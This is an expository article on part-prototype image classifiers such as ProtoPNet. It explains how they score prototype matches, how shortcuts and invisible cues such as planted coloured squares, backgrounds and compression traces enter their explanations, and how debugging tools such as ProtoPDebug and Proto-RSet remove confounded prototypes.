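# Shortcuts and uninterpretable features in part-prototype networks

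## How part-prototype networks classify images, and where a hidden cue can enter

A part-prototype network is an image classifier that scores how well parts of an image match stored examples, called prototypes, and adds up those scores to choose a class. Given a photograph of a bird, the network might match its head to the head of a clay-coloured sparrow in a training photograph and its wing to another sparrow's wing, and show that these matches together give the sparrow a higher score than any other species. Builders of these networks present the list of matches as the explanation of the decision. Most image classifiers provide no such list and turn pixels into a label through millions of multiplications, so anyone who wants a reason has to reconstruct one afterwards.

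*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) started this line of work by introducing ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network. The paper tested it mainly on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species that has since become the usual test for these models. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, surveyed 53 papers on this approach from 2019 to 2025, 42 of them on images. Some variants share prototypes between classes or arrange them in a decision tree. Another, ProtoViT, builds on a transformer (a newer kind of neural network) and lets a prototype break up into smaller pieces.

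All of these networks compare lists of numbers that a neural network computes from the picture. Two patches can match because both show a streaked brown crown, or because of something in the pixels that no one looking at the patches would notice. The explanation on the screen would be the same in either case.

### From pixels to a class score

ProtoPNet begins with a backbone, a neural network that turns an image into numbers. Chen and colleagues used standard convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of labelled photographs, and added two small layers on top. The backbone turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 positions. Each position holds a latent vector, a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers between 0 and 1, with the length depending on the version. Each vector corresponds roughly to a square of 32 by 32 pixels in the image. The network learns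 to produce these numbers during training, and nobody assigns them meanings.

A prototype is a vector of the same length. ProtoPNet has ten per class, so 2,000 for the 200 bird species. The network measures the distance from every prototype to each of the 49 latent vectors, which makes 98,000 comparisons per photograph, and converts each distance into a similarity score. Write d for the distance (the ordinary straight-line distance, extended to hundreds of dimensions) and ε for a small positive constant. The score is

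log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

If the two vectors are identical, d is 0 and the score reaches its maximum, log(1/ε). As d grows, the fraction approaches 1 and the score falls towards 0.

Published versions of the formula differ in whether the distance is squared, which changes the scores for the same vectors. Chen and colleagues print the squared distance, as do *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) and Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond L2*. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) print the plain distance in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) prints a bare d, but its text describes a squared distance, so that version seems to agree with the original.

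Each prototype now has a 7-by-7 map of scores, and the network keeps only the map's largest score. A head prototype therefore contributes a single number, wherever in the picture the best match lies. In Chen and colleagues' example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 on a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 on a head prototype of Brewer's sparrow.

The final layer computes a total for each class by multiplying each of the 2,000 scores by a weight and adding the results. After training, the weight is around 1 between a prototype and its own class and close to 0 between a prototype and any other class. The network predicts the class with the highest total. For a test photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head match scored 6.499 and the wing match 4.392 before weighting, and the remaining woodpecker prototypes also contributed to the total.

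Prototypes reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all. ProtoPNet classified 76.1% to 80.2% of cropped bird photographs correctly, depending on the backbone. This was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than the same backbone without prototypes, and with the two oldest backbones it was higher. Adding together the class scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%.

### Training, projection and display

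Training has three stages, which can repeat. In the first, the backbone and the prototypes change together while the final weights stay fixed, at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. The quantity to minimise is

cross-entropy + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for giving the right label a low probability. The cluster cost, Clst, is the smallest squared distance between any of an image's latent vectors and any prototype of its own class, averaged over all training images. Lowering it pulls at least one patch of every sparrow photograph towards a sparrow prototype. The separation cost, Sep, is the negative of the same average computed with the prototypes of other classes, so lowering it pushes sparrow patches away from gull prototypes. The two λs set the weights of Clst and Sep.

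The only human input is a species label for each image. Nobody marks where the head or the wing is, which saves a great deal of labour, and Chen and colleagues count this as an advantage. But it also means that no term in the training loss distinguishes a wing bar from anything else that accompanies the species. Suppose one number in the latent vector is 0.9 in every sparrow photograph and 0.1 in all others, and each prototype has the value of its own species. That number adds 0.64 to every squared distance between a sparrow patch and another species' prototype, and nothing to distances within the species. The separation cost therefore falls and the cluster cost stays the same, whether or not the number measures plumage.

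The second stage is projection. Until then, a prototype is a list of numbers that doesn't correspond to any photograph. Projection replaces it with the nearest latent vector from the training images of its class. The prototype then equals the vector of one real image patch, so the network's builders can show people that patch as a picture of the prototype.

Moving 2,000 prototypes could easily upset the classifier, and Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about when it does not. Take an image that the network classified correctly before projection. The theorem has these conditions:

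- For each prototype, the image's nearest latent vector is the same one before and after projection.
- No prototype moves far, compared with its distance from that nearest vector. The limit depends on a number δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.5, a prototype of the correct class may move by at most 22% of that distance, which may itself be no more than 0.71, and a prototype of a wrong class by at most 18%, less a small allowance of √ε.
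- Every class has the same number of prototypes, m′.
- The final weights are exactly 1 within a class and 0 across classes.

Then the total for the correct class falls by at most Δ = m′ · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), and the total for any wrong class rises by at most Δ. If the correct class was ahead by at least 2Δ, the prediction does not change.

This requirement is demanding with ten prototypes per class. The product (1 + δ)(2 − δ) is greater than 2 for every permitted δ, so with natural logarithms Δ is always above 6.9 and the lead must exceed 13.8 points. The woodpecker's head and wing matches add up to 10.9 points. Strictly speaking, the condition on the weights also fails in the first round of training, because the cross-class weights are still at −0.5 when projection happens. However, the theorem gives a sufficient condition, not a necessary one, so predictions with a smaller lead may well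 survive projection too.

More importantly, the theorem is about labels. Projection guarantees that the prototype is the vector of a patch from a real photograph of the right class, but not that later patches will match that vector for a reason a person would give. Projection copies the whole latent vector, so if one of its numbers tracks something other than the bird, the prototype includes that number too.

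The third stage trains only the final weights. An added penalty pushes the cross-class weights to about zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is a sparrow because it does not look like a gull".

To show a prototype as a picture, ProtoPNet runs the prototype's source image through the network again and enlarges the 7-by-7 map of scores to the size of the photograph. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* describes the enlargement as cubic interpolation, which fills in smooth values between the 49 known ones. The enlarged map is laid over the photograph as a heat map. The displayed patch is the smallest rectangle that encloses the top 5% of pixels in the heat map. Those pixels number about 2,500, equal in area to two and a half grid squares, so the patch's outline is much finer than the grid of scores behind it.

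### The argument for models of this kind

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who co-developed ProtoPNet, makes the general case for such networks in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She objects to the common practice of training an opaque model and then fitting a second model to explain it. She argues that the second model cannot be fully faithful, because if it were, it would equal the first and make the first superfluous. An explanation that agrees with the original model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has no good reason to trust either model. She recommends using models whose own reasoning people can check, at least for high-stakes decisions such as parole or medical diagnosis. She disputes that this has to reduce accuracy, and says she has yet to come across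 a high-stakes application that needed a fully black-box model.

For images, she mainly criticizes saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered to an ordinary classifier. She shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one with the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other with the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Such maps show where the relevant pixels are but not what the network did with them. ProtoPNet also shows that a region counted because it resembles a particular example. The similarities and weights it displays are, in her words, "the actual computations of the model".

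Rudin also makes a practical argument, that an interpretable model would have exposed a problem found in a network trained on chest X-rays. Researchers noticed that the network was picking up the word "portable" printed on some of the images, which indicates the type of X-ray machine and not what is in the chest. Rudin writes that with an interpretable model, this would never have gone unnoticed. That is believable for a printed word, because a prototype that relies on the word would probably appear as a patch with letters in it, and a radiologist would ask why.

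The argument is strongest for the last step of the computation. The class total is a weighted sum, so anyone can see how many points a given prototype contributed or work out what happens without it. Even then, a user has to see enough of the terms. The original recommendation for ProtoPNet was to show a fixed number of the best-matching prototypes, but Soria and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance how many are needed to guarantee the prediction. Their method adds prototypes to the explanation until no possible values of the remaining ones could change the predicted class. This guarantee applies to the sum and takes the similarity scores as given.

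The scores are hard to check because they come from the backbone, which is the same kind of network that Rudin calls a black box. Her complaint about saliency maps applies here too: a person can see which region matched which example, but not whether colour, shape or texture produced the match. Elhadri and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. Some later designs show several patches for each prototype, but the user still has to guess what the patches have in common. Another, LucidPPN, separates colour from the rest but leaves shape and texture mixed.

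Hoffmann and colleagues argue that for ProtoPNet's explanations to work as claimed, the network must rate two patches as similar exactly when a person would. This requirement is strong in both directions, and nothing in the formula enforces it.

### A worked example with two numbers

In an invented example, a latent vector has only two numbers. The first describes shape, such as the outline of a bird's head, and the second describes a cue that no one can see in the picture. The prototype is (0.8, 0.6), and ε is 0.0001.

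A new photograph contains a patch with the vector (0.7, 0.6). Its shape value differs slightly from the prototype's, and its cue value matches exactly. The squared distance is 0.1² + 0² = 0.01, and the score is log(1.01 / 0.0101), which is 4.61.

Now something changes only the cue, so the patch becomes (0.7, 0.1). The picture looks the same to a person, and the shape number is unchanged. The squared distance is now 0.1² + 0.5² = 0.26, and the score is log(1.26 / 0.2601), or 1.58. The match score has dropped by 3.03 points, and with a weight of 1, so has the class total. If the runner-up was less than 3.03 points behind, the label changes.

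The right cue can also make up for a worse shape. Suppose the same photograph has a second patch at (0.5, 0.6), which has the right cue but a shape three times as far from the prototype's as the first patch's. It scores 2.49, higher than the first patch, whose cue is wrong. Since the network keeps only the maximum, the heat map would now peak on the part of the picture that looks less like the prototype.

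The formula is steepest where the match is best. A perfect match scores 9.21 with this ε, and an offset of 0.1 in either number cuts that in half, to 4.61. So a small disagreement in the cue does the most damage to exactly those matches that look most convincing in an explanation. (Without the square, the two scores in the example would be 2.40 and 1.09. The drop is smaller and goes the same way.)

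Changing the similarity formula would not remove the problem, because any score computed from the whole vector will respond to whatever the backbone has encoded in it. Several of the nine part-prototype networks that Soria and colleagues list, including TesNet and PIP-Net, replace straight-line distance with cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors. In the example, the cosine still falls from 0.998 to 0.877 when the cue changes.

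The example is simplified. A real latent vector has hundreds of numbers, shape and cue may be spread over many of them, and a cue can be present in the vector but too weak to affect any decision. The arithmetic shows that a score can change greatly without any visible change, but only experiments can show how much an invisible cue matters in a given network.

### Why training picks up shortcuts

Research on shortcuts offers an explanation for why a network might use something other than the birds in its images, even when it is trained on thousands of good bird photographs. Most of this research is older than the related work on prototypes.

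A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data but fails when conditions change, because it uses a cue only accidentally linked to the class. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) reaches this definition by narrowing down the possible rules. Some rules fit the training images, and some of those also fit new images from the same source, which is what an ordinary test set contains. The intended rule and every shortcut fit both sets of images, so telling them apart requires images that differ systematically from the training data.

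Their toy example is a small network that sorts stars from moons. In the training images the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, and dropped to random guessing when the layout changed. It had learned position. Shape would have worked just as well on the training images, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the data favours shape, and the preference for it comes entirely from the people looking on. (A convolutional network could not have taken this particular shortcut, because its design makes position hard to use. There are plenty of others.)

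In photographs the cue is often a confounder, a feature that accompanies the class in the training data but doesn't define it. The standard example is grass. Cows mostly stand on it, so a rule that detects grass finds most cows but misses cows on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues also mention much subtler cues, such as high-frequency patterns, which are very fine variations between neighbouring pixels and almost invisible to the human eye. Such cues persist even in larger datasets.

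Geirhos and colleagues explain why networks learn the cue rather than the cow with the "Principle of Least Effort", a phrase borrowed from linguistics, and point to several pressures in training. Under cross-entropy loss, a network tends to stop learning once it has a simple predictor that works. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, also favours simple functions. This account describes a tendency more than it explains it, since it leaves open what makes one cue easier to learn than another.

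Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, studied that question by separating two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the right label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated artificial data from two hidden features, a core feature that indicated the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that did so less often, and mixed both into inputs of 100 numbers. They made the shortcut more available by scaling it up, then compared the trained networks' reliance on it with that of a statistically optimal classifier.

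When the shortcut was sufficiently more available than the core feature, the networks relied more on the shortcut, even though it predicted less well. In one setting, the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong in the input as the core feature. The networks over-relied on it, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

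Hermann and colleagues support this with a derivation for simple two-layer networks, under some approximations. Let a be the strength of a feature in the input and μ a number that rises with its predictivity. A network with ReLU units, a common type of nonlinear unit, is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 whenever a₁μ₁ is greater than a₂μ₂. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. In this derivation, the network therefore becomes more sensitive to the worse predictor once that feature is about 24% stronger in the input. The derivation covers an idealised network, so the 24% is best treated as an illustration of how small a difference in strength can be enough.

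Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in pictures. A standard image network, ResNet-18, relied more on whichever of two coloured shapes covered more pixels, even when the smaller shape was the better predictor. On photographs of birds against land or water backgrounds, it relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Accuracy on birds in front of the "wrong" background rose when the researchers made the bird larger, removed patches of background or took away the background's colour.

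Neither of these works is about prototypes, but there is no obvious reason why their findings would not apply to ProtoPNet, which trains its backbone with cross-entropy, uses the same kinds of nonlinear layers and starts from ImageNet weights. If a cue's availability depends partly on how many pixels it covers, a trace that covers the whole picture should be easy to learn. It would be present at all 49 grid positions, including whichever one shows the head. This is an extrapolation from coloured shapes and backgrounds, though a fairly natural one.

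ProtoPNet has one defence against irrelevant prototypes. Chen and colleagues noticed that prototypes whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of classes usually show background, and that the network can drop them automatically. This removes prototypes of sky and leaves that appear behind every species, but not prototypes of a confounder. A confounder is by definition associated with one class, so the nearest patches of its prototype come mostly from that class, just as they do for a good head prototype.

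### Where the cue can sit

In the two-number example, the second number stood for something invisible, but it could stand for other things. What a person can discover by inspecting the prototypes depends on what that number stands for.

Sometimes the cue is easy to see in the displayed image patch, which makes it a visible shortcut. Elhadri and colleagues show that PIP-Net, a later part-prototype network, learned a prototype for the coloured patches that appear only next to benign skin lesions in its training data. In this case, as Rudin hopes, someone who knows the subject can look through the prototypes, find the one with the coloured patch and remove it, if there are few enough prototypes to look through and the person recognises the coloured patch as irrelevant.

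When a cue is invisible, the displayed patch may show a bird's head in the right place, but the score depends partly on a signal in those same pixels that a person cannot see or name. Hoffmann and colleagues report that removing compression traces from a photograph can lower its scores sharply while the picture looks the same. Even an expert cannot find such a cue by inspecting the prototype. It can be found by changing it while holding everything visible constant and checking whether the score changes. An invisible cue is not necessarily a shortcut. If it belongs to the thing itself, as a faint texture in diseased tissue might, it could keep working when conditions change, and the only problem would be that the explanation omits it.

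Finally, the display may point to the wrong place. The heat map is drawn as if each grid position corresponded to the square of pixels beneath it. In a deep convolutional network, each latent vector also depends on pixels well outside its square, so the rectangle can enclose a bird's head while part of the evidence comes from the branch the bird is sitting on. In such a case, the cue may be entirely visible in the image but outside the area the heat map highlights. Elhadri and colleagues describe a benchmark for this kind of error that alters the image's background and measures how much the prototype's score changes. If the score drops although the pixels inside the rectangle are unchanged, some of the evidence was outside it.

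## Coloured squares in bird photographs: shortcuts that users can see and remove

A shortcut is easiest to study when researchers plant it themselves, because they then know what the cue is and which images contain it. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) pasted a coloured square into every CUB-200-2011 training photograph of the first 100 species, using a different colour for each species. They left the photographs of the other 100 species unchanged. Each square was a fifth as wide and a fifth as high as the photograph and was placed at random. The validation and test photographs had no squares.

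The colour of the square alone identifies half of the species in the training photographs but none in the validation photographs. The ProtoPNet that Donnelly and colleagues trained on this data learned the colours to some extent. One of its prototypes for the rhinoceros auklet, a seabird, matched the orange squares in the auklet photographs rather than the bird. Users who look at that prototype see a patch of orange instead of part of a bird.

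Donnelly and colleagues then asked lay people from the crowdworking site Prolific to find and remove such prototypes. After each removal, the researchers' method, Proto-RSet, computed new final weights for the remaining prototypes. The 31 users in the analysis removed an average of 80.8 prototypes (standard deviation 44.6) in an average of 33.6 minutes, 2.1 of which were spent on computing.

The researchers also gave each user's list of removals to three other methods. One was ProtoPDebug, an older tool that retrains the network (*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2022). The table gives means and standard deviations over the users' lists.

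| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in validation accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 ± 1.3 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 ± 52.4 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Set the removed prototypes' weights to zero | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Retrain the final layer with a penalty on those weights | 8.4 ± 0.2 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |

ProtoPDebug has the best average, +0.8 points, but its results vary widely. With 31 lists and a standard deviation of 10.4 points, the standard error is about 1.9 points, so the average is compatible with no change or a small loss. Some lists produced a much worse network. Proto-RSet lost half a point fairly consistently and took about 1/45 of the time. Retraining only the final layer did about as well in 8.4 minutes, but its penalty only discourages the use of a removed prototype, so some weight can remain.

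No method clearly raised accuracy. The validation photographs contain no squares, so a square prototype rarely had anything to match and did little direct harm, which left little to gain from removing it. During training, the network presumably learned less about the birds than it would have without the squares, and removing prototypes doesn't make up for that. It is unclear how much less it learned, because the comparison doesn't include a ProtoPNet trained on clean photographs.

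The loss of 6.4 points probably arose because this network used cosine similarity, which gives a prototype some score on almost any image. A species that loses several prototypes therefore has a lower total score than other species until the other weights are adjusted.

The study is weaker evidence on whether people would discover a shortcut they had not heard of, because the instructions told users to remove prototypes that focused on colour patches. Users earned nothing unless they removed at least 10% of the colour-patch prototypes and no more than two others, and those who found them all within 30 minutes got a $10 bonus. Even so, Donnelly and colleagues rejected 20 of the 51 people who finished, for finding too few or removing too many others, and only four earned the bonus. The network was also a favourable case. The researchers ran a search over training settings and chose the network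 with the largest gap between training and validation accuracy, which suggested heavy reliance on the squares.

The researchers' own inspection found that only 27 of the network's 1,509 prototypes were clearly confounded, meaning the prototype's rectangle and its three closest training patches all showed a square. Since 100 species had squares, at least 73 of them had no such prototype. The network may not have used the square for those species, or it may have mixed the colour into prototypes that also show part of a bird. Users removed three times as many prototypes as the researchers had listed, so they evidently came across many that were less clear-cut.

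### ProtoPDebug: a list of forbidden patches

The obvious way to fix a bad prototype is to delete it, and *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* describes people doing this by hand. Bontempelli and colleagues argue that deletion is fragile in a ProtoPNet. If the other prototypes then continue training, one of them can learn the square again, because the square is still in the data and still predicts the label. If the other prototypes stay fixed and only the final weights change, the network is left with prototypes that may be poor, because it could rely on the square while they were being trained.

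ProtoPDebug therefore keeps a record of what the user has rejected. It works in rounds:

1. For each prototype, the program finds the training images on which it scores highest (five in the bird experiments) and shows each one with its heat map.
2. The user marks any image where the highlighted region is a confounder. The program cuts out the box that contains 95% of the prototype's activation, runs the cut-out through the backbone and stores the result in a forbidden list, either for one class or for all classes.
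3. The user can also mark good regions, which go into a second list of patches to remember.
4. The program retrains the network with an added penalty for matching the forbidden patches and, if wanted, a reward for matching the good ones.
5. The rounds end when the user finds no more confounders.

The penalty in step 4 uses ProtoPNet's own similarity score. Write s(p, f) for the score between a prototype p and a forbidden vector f, and v for the number of classes. For each class y, the program takes the highest score between any of the class's prototypes and any vector on its forbidden list, and averages over the classes:

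forgetting loss = (1/v) · Σ_y max s(p, f)

In the bird experiments this loss had a weight of 100 and the constant ε in the score was 10⁻⁸. A prototype identical to a forbidden vector then scores 18.4. With five classes, that one prototype adds 100 × 18.4 / 5 = 368 to the training loss, whereas guessing at random among the classes gives a cross-entropy of only 1.6. Even at a squared distance of 1, the penalty is about 14. No gain in accuracy on the training images could offset the penalty for keeping the square.

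One cut-out covers every image that contains the same square. An older method, IAIA-BL, needs a person to mark the relevant pixels in each image, and penalises prototypes that respond elsewhere. Bontempelli and colleagues compared IAIA-BL with ProtoPDebug on the first five species of CUB-200-2011. They pasted coloured squares into the training photographs of three species (two albatrosses and the crested auklet), using a different colour for each species, and left the test photographs clean. Every network had two prototypes per species. ProtoPDebug received three cut-outs, one for each colour.

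All the networks scored nearly perfectly on the training photographs, so the training results did not reveal a problem. On the test photographs, the ordinary ProtoPNet scored far below the one trained without squares. IAIA-BL did no better than the ordinary network with three marked images, and it scored below the network trained without squares even when every training image was marked. ProtoPDebug matched the network trained without squares, but it sometimes chose water as a prototype instead of a coloured square, because nobody had put water on the forbidden list.

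Bontempelli and colleagues next used confounders that were already in the photographs. To find species for which the background mattered, they trained one ProtoPNet on birds with the background removed and another on whole photographs, then tested both on birds pasted onto another species' background. They kept the 20 species on which the two networks differed most, and corrected prototypes only for the five worst. In each round, ten new lay participants judged whether a highlighted patch covered part of the bird or only background, and a patch went on the forbidden list if 80% of them said background. Participants took about six seconds per image and agreed 96% of the time.

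The uncorrected network had prototypes for branches and sky. Correction removed most of these, but the network then learned a prototype of the sea for the black-footed albatross. After a second correction, the participants accepted all the prototypes. The mean F1 score for the five species rose from 0.56 to 0.69. (F1 combines the share of a species' photographs that the network finds with the share of its guesses for that species that are right.) The gain was large for the yellow-bellied flycatcher, from 0.38 to 0.64, and small for the seaside sparrow, from 0.51 to 0.52. The share of the strongest activation that fell on the bird rose from 0.68 to 0.90.

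Nobody had planted these confounders, unlike the coloured squares, so this is better evidence that ordinary people can spot one. But the participants only had to tell bird from background, which is easy, and the researchers had picked the species for which that distinction mattered most. The sea prototype also suggests that one round of inspection may not be enough, because a forbidden list blocks only the cues on it, and the retrained network may rely on another cue that predicts the label.

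A third test used chest X-rays, in which confounders were widespread. The network had to separate COVID-19 scans from scans without any disease. According to the first version of Bontempelli and colleagues' paper, it trained on 7,390 negative and 250 positive scans, and the 1,147 negative and 597 positive test scans came from different collections. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and marked only obvious errors, such as prototypes on arms, elbows or the area outside the body. F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54 over three corrections.

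The initial score was very low. If the score is an average over both classes, as in the experiment with squares, a classifier that calls every scan positive would get 0.255 on this test set. The uncorrected network called far too many scans positive. Doubling the score is a real improvement, but 0.54 is still poor, and a doctor might well object to prototypes that the researchers accepted.

In all these experiments, Bontempelli and colleagues kept the backbone's pretrained layers fixed and switched off projection. They had noticed that projection pulled prototypes towards the confounders in confounded data, which would have put the ordinary ProtoPNet at an unfair disadvantage. The experiments therefore don't show how well ProtoPDebug works in a network that projects its prototypes, as ProtoPNet normally does.

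### Proto-RSet: choosing among networks that are equally good

Users have to wait for the network to retrain before they can see whether a correction worked. Proto-RSet avoids this by computing many acceptable networks in advance. A Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind whose loss is close to the lowest possible. Nobody can compute this set for a whole ProtoPNet, because the backbone has millions of parameters and the loss has no simple shape, so Donnelly and colleagues keep the backbone and the prototypes fixed and vary only the final weights. Each prototype can count only towards its own class, so it has a single weight.

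What remains is logistic regression on the similarity scores, which has a single lowest loss. Write w for the list of weights, w* for the best list and L for the training loss. Near w*, the loss is approximately

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how fast the loss rises when weights change alone or together. Proto-RSet accepts every w whose approximate loss is at most θ. In most of the experiments θ was 1.1 times the lowest loss. The accepted weights fill an ellipsoid around w*, with one dimension for each prototype.

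Removing a prototype means requiring its weight to be zero, and the weights that satisfy this lie on a plane. The plane intersects the ellipsoid in a smaller ellipsoid, and the user can remove another prototype in the same way, starting from this smaller ellipsoid. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, every accepted network uses that prototype, and the program reports that it cannot be removed.

An invented example with two weights shows how other prototypes can compensate when one is removed. A class has a head prototype with a best weight of 3 and a square prototype with a best weight of 2. The lowest loss is 0.50 and θ is 0.55, so the loss may rise by at most 0.05. H has 0.04 on its diagonal and 0.03 off it, because the two prototypes usually match on the same photographs. Setting the square's weight to zero and leaving the head's at 3 raises the loss by ½ × 0.04 × 2² = 0.08, which exceeds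 the limit. Also raising the head's weight to 4.5 reduces the increase to 0.035, which is within the limit. If the off-diagonal entries were 0, changing the head's weight would not help, and the program would not remove the square.

The same thing happens in real networks. When Donnelly and colleagues removed an arbitrary prototype of the least auklet, another small seabird, the weight of a second least auklet prototype rose from 5.0 to 9.0. Bontempelli and colleagues had expected poor results from changing only the final weights. The difference is probably due to the number of prototypes. Their networks had two per species, so losing one left only one to identify the species. The network in the user study had between seven and eight per species on average, so some of the others could compensate.

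Proto-RSet guarantees that a removed prototype has a weight of exactly zero and cannot come back, since nothing retrains the prototypes. It also guarantees, as far as the approximation holds, that the loss on the training data stays below θ. Neither guarantee covers accuracy on new photographs, which Donnelly and colleagues tested by removing up to 100 random prototypes from each of 18 networks trained on birds, cars or dogs. Test accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. It also stayed high when they fixed the removed weights at zero and optimised the rest from scratch. So the ellipsoid mostly contributes speed, with each removal taking a few seconds at most, and a way to detect when a removal is impossible.

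Donnelly and colleagues compared Proto-RSet with ProtoPDebug by giving both methods the feedback of one user, picked at random from those who had found all 27 clear cases. They then counted the remaining prototypes whose rectangles lay mostly on a square. ProtoPDebug's network had 21, or 6.3% of its prototypes, and Proto-RSet's had 7, or 0.5%. The user had not marked those seven, and marking them would have guaranteed their removal. With ProtoPDebug, retraining can produce new square prototypes even after the user has rejected the old ones. These results come from one user's feedback and one network per method, so the exact proportions shouldn't carry much weight.

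A guarantee about the training loss is awkward when the training data contain the shortcut, because the squares predict the species there and a network that ignores them has a higher training loss than one that uses them. For the user study, Donnelly and colleagues therefore raised θ to 1.2 times the lowest loss, which was enough for these squares. With a much stronger shortcut, though, the program could mark the prototype that most needs removing as indispensable.

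### The skin-cancer prototype that could not go

Donnelly and colleagues ran into the same kind of refusal in a more realistic setting. They trained a ProtoPNet on HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion photographs in seven categories, some benign and some malignant. The trained network had 21 distinct prototypes. The researchers, who are not dermatologists, judged that ten either lay outside the lesion or repeated another prototype.

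Proto-RSet removed nine of the ten, leaving the network with 12 prototypes. Test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The small rise could be chance, but the nine prototypes were clearly not needed. The tenth also looked confounded, but the program reported that no accepted network could omit it. When the researchers deleted it anyway, recomputed the set and repeated the other removals, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

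Donnelly and colleagues consider this a success for the tool because it prevented a change "strongly contradicted by the data". The tool did prevent a large loss of accuracy on this dataset. Whether it prevented a mistake depends on why the network needed the prototype, and there are at least three possible reasons.

The skin around the lesion, or something in the background, may correlate with a diagnosis throughout the dataset. If so, the prototype is a confounder, and accuracy fell because the test photographs contain the same confounder as the training photographs. The fall of 12.5 points would then measure how much of the network's accuracy came from the shortcut, which is a reason to distrust the network rather than to keep the prototype.

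The heat map may also point to the wrong place, so that a prototype that seems to show bare skin depends on the lesion next to it. Removing the prototype would then discard sound medical information.

The reason may instead be structural. Each prototype counts only towards its own class, and the 21 prototypes average three for each of the seven classes. If the nine removals had left this prototype as the only one for its diagnosis, deleting it would remove all evidence for that diagnosis, whatever the prototype responds to.

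A follow-up experiment shows that this prototype was not necessary. Donnelly and colleagues drew 25 new prototypes at random from the latent vectors of training images. Nine of these lay mainly on the background. With the new prototypes added, Proto-RSet could remove all ten original suspects and the nine new ones, and the remaining 27 prototypes gave the same test accuracy as the original network. This result fits the structural reason best, but it doesn't exclude the others. The new prototypes come from the same backbone and the same photographs, so a patch that shows a lesion could still encode some of what the tenth prototype detected. Deciding between the reasons would require altering the surrounding skin to see whether the score changes, or testing the network on photographs from another clinic.

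### What removal leaves in the network

The same doubt applies to the birds. The backbone in the user study was trained on photographs with squares, and Proto-RSet doesn't change it, so its latent vectors still encode an orange square after users have removed every orange prototype. The square can no longer add points to the auklet directly, but it may still do so indirectly. Suppose the auklet's head prototype comes from a photograph in which the square was close to the head. The latent vector at the head can then encode some of the square's colour, and projection copies the whole vector into the prototype. Users who inspected this prototype would see only a head and have no reason to remove it, yet it would score higher on heads next to an orange square.

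Proto-RSet could even favour such a prototype, because it chooses the new weights by their loss on the training photographs, where a head prototype with some orange in it predicts the auklet better than one without. It is unknown whether this happened or how much. Neither the user study nor the five-species experiment could detect it, because their test photographs had no squares, so they measured only how well a corrected network recognises birds without the cue. A direct test would paste the auklet's orange square onto photographs of other species and count how many the corrected network classifies as auklets.

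Some methods also retrain the backbone and take richer feedback than a yes or no. In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues split prototypes to suit a user's preferences. In *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 5 for heat maps on bird photographs, based mainly on how well the highlighted area covered the bird. They used 500 rated examples to train a second network, called a reward model, which correctly predicted which of two heat maps people had rated higher in 90% of test pairs.

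Li and colleagues then use the reward model to repair the prototypes. They move prototypes with low predicted ratings towards better-rated patches, replace the worst ones with randomly drawn patches that have acceptable predicted ratings, and retrain the whole network with ProtoPNet's original loss. With a ResNet-50 backbone, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 56.4% after the prototypes changed and rose to 80.3% after retraining. Four of the other five networks also finished above their starting accuracy, and the one with DenseNet-161 finished 0.3 percentage points below. Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy and good explanations do not conflict in the long run.

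This does little to remove shortcuts in the backbone, because the final training uses the original images and the original loss, so a cue that predicted the label before still does. ProtoPDebug, by contrast, adds a penalty for known cues at this stage. The reward model receives only the photograph and the heat map, so a prototype gets a high rating if its heat map lies on the bird, even if its score responds to one of the compression traces that Hoffmann and colleagues found rather than to the shape of the beak. Li and colleagues point out that people may also make the opposite error, giving low ratings to prototypes that respond to texture or contrast because the heat map looks confusing, even when those features help to tell the birds apart.

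## Equipment marks and text in medical images

Ordinary medical images contain marks such as colour charts beside a mole, letters in the corner of an X-ray, plaster casts or the edge of a hospital bed. Any of these can correlate with a diagnosis in the training data. The most detailed experiments on such marks used PIP-Net, which makes its prototypes differently from ProtoPNet.

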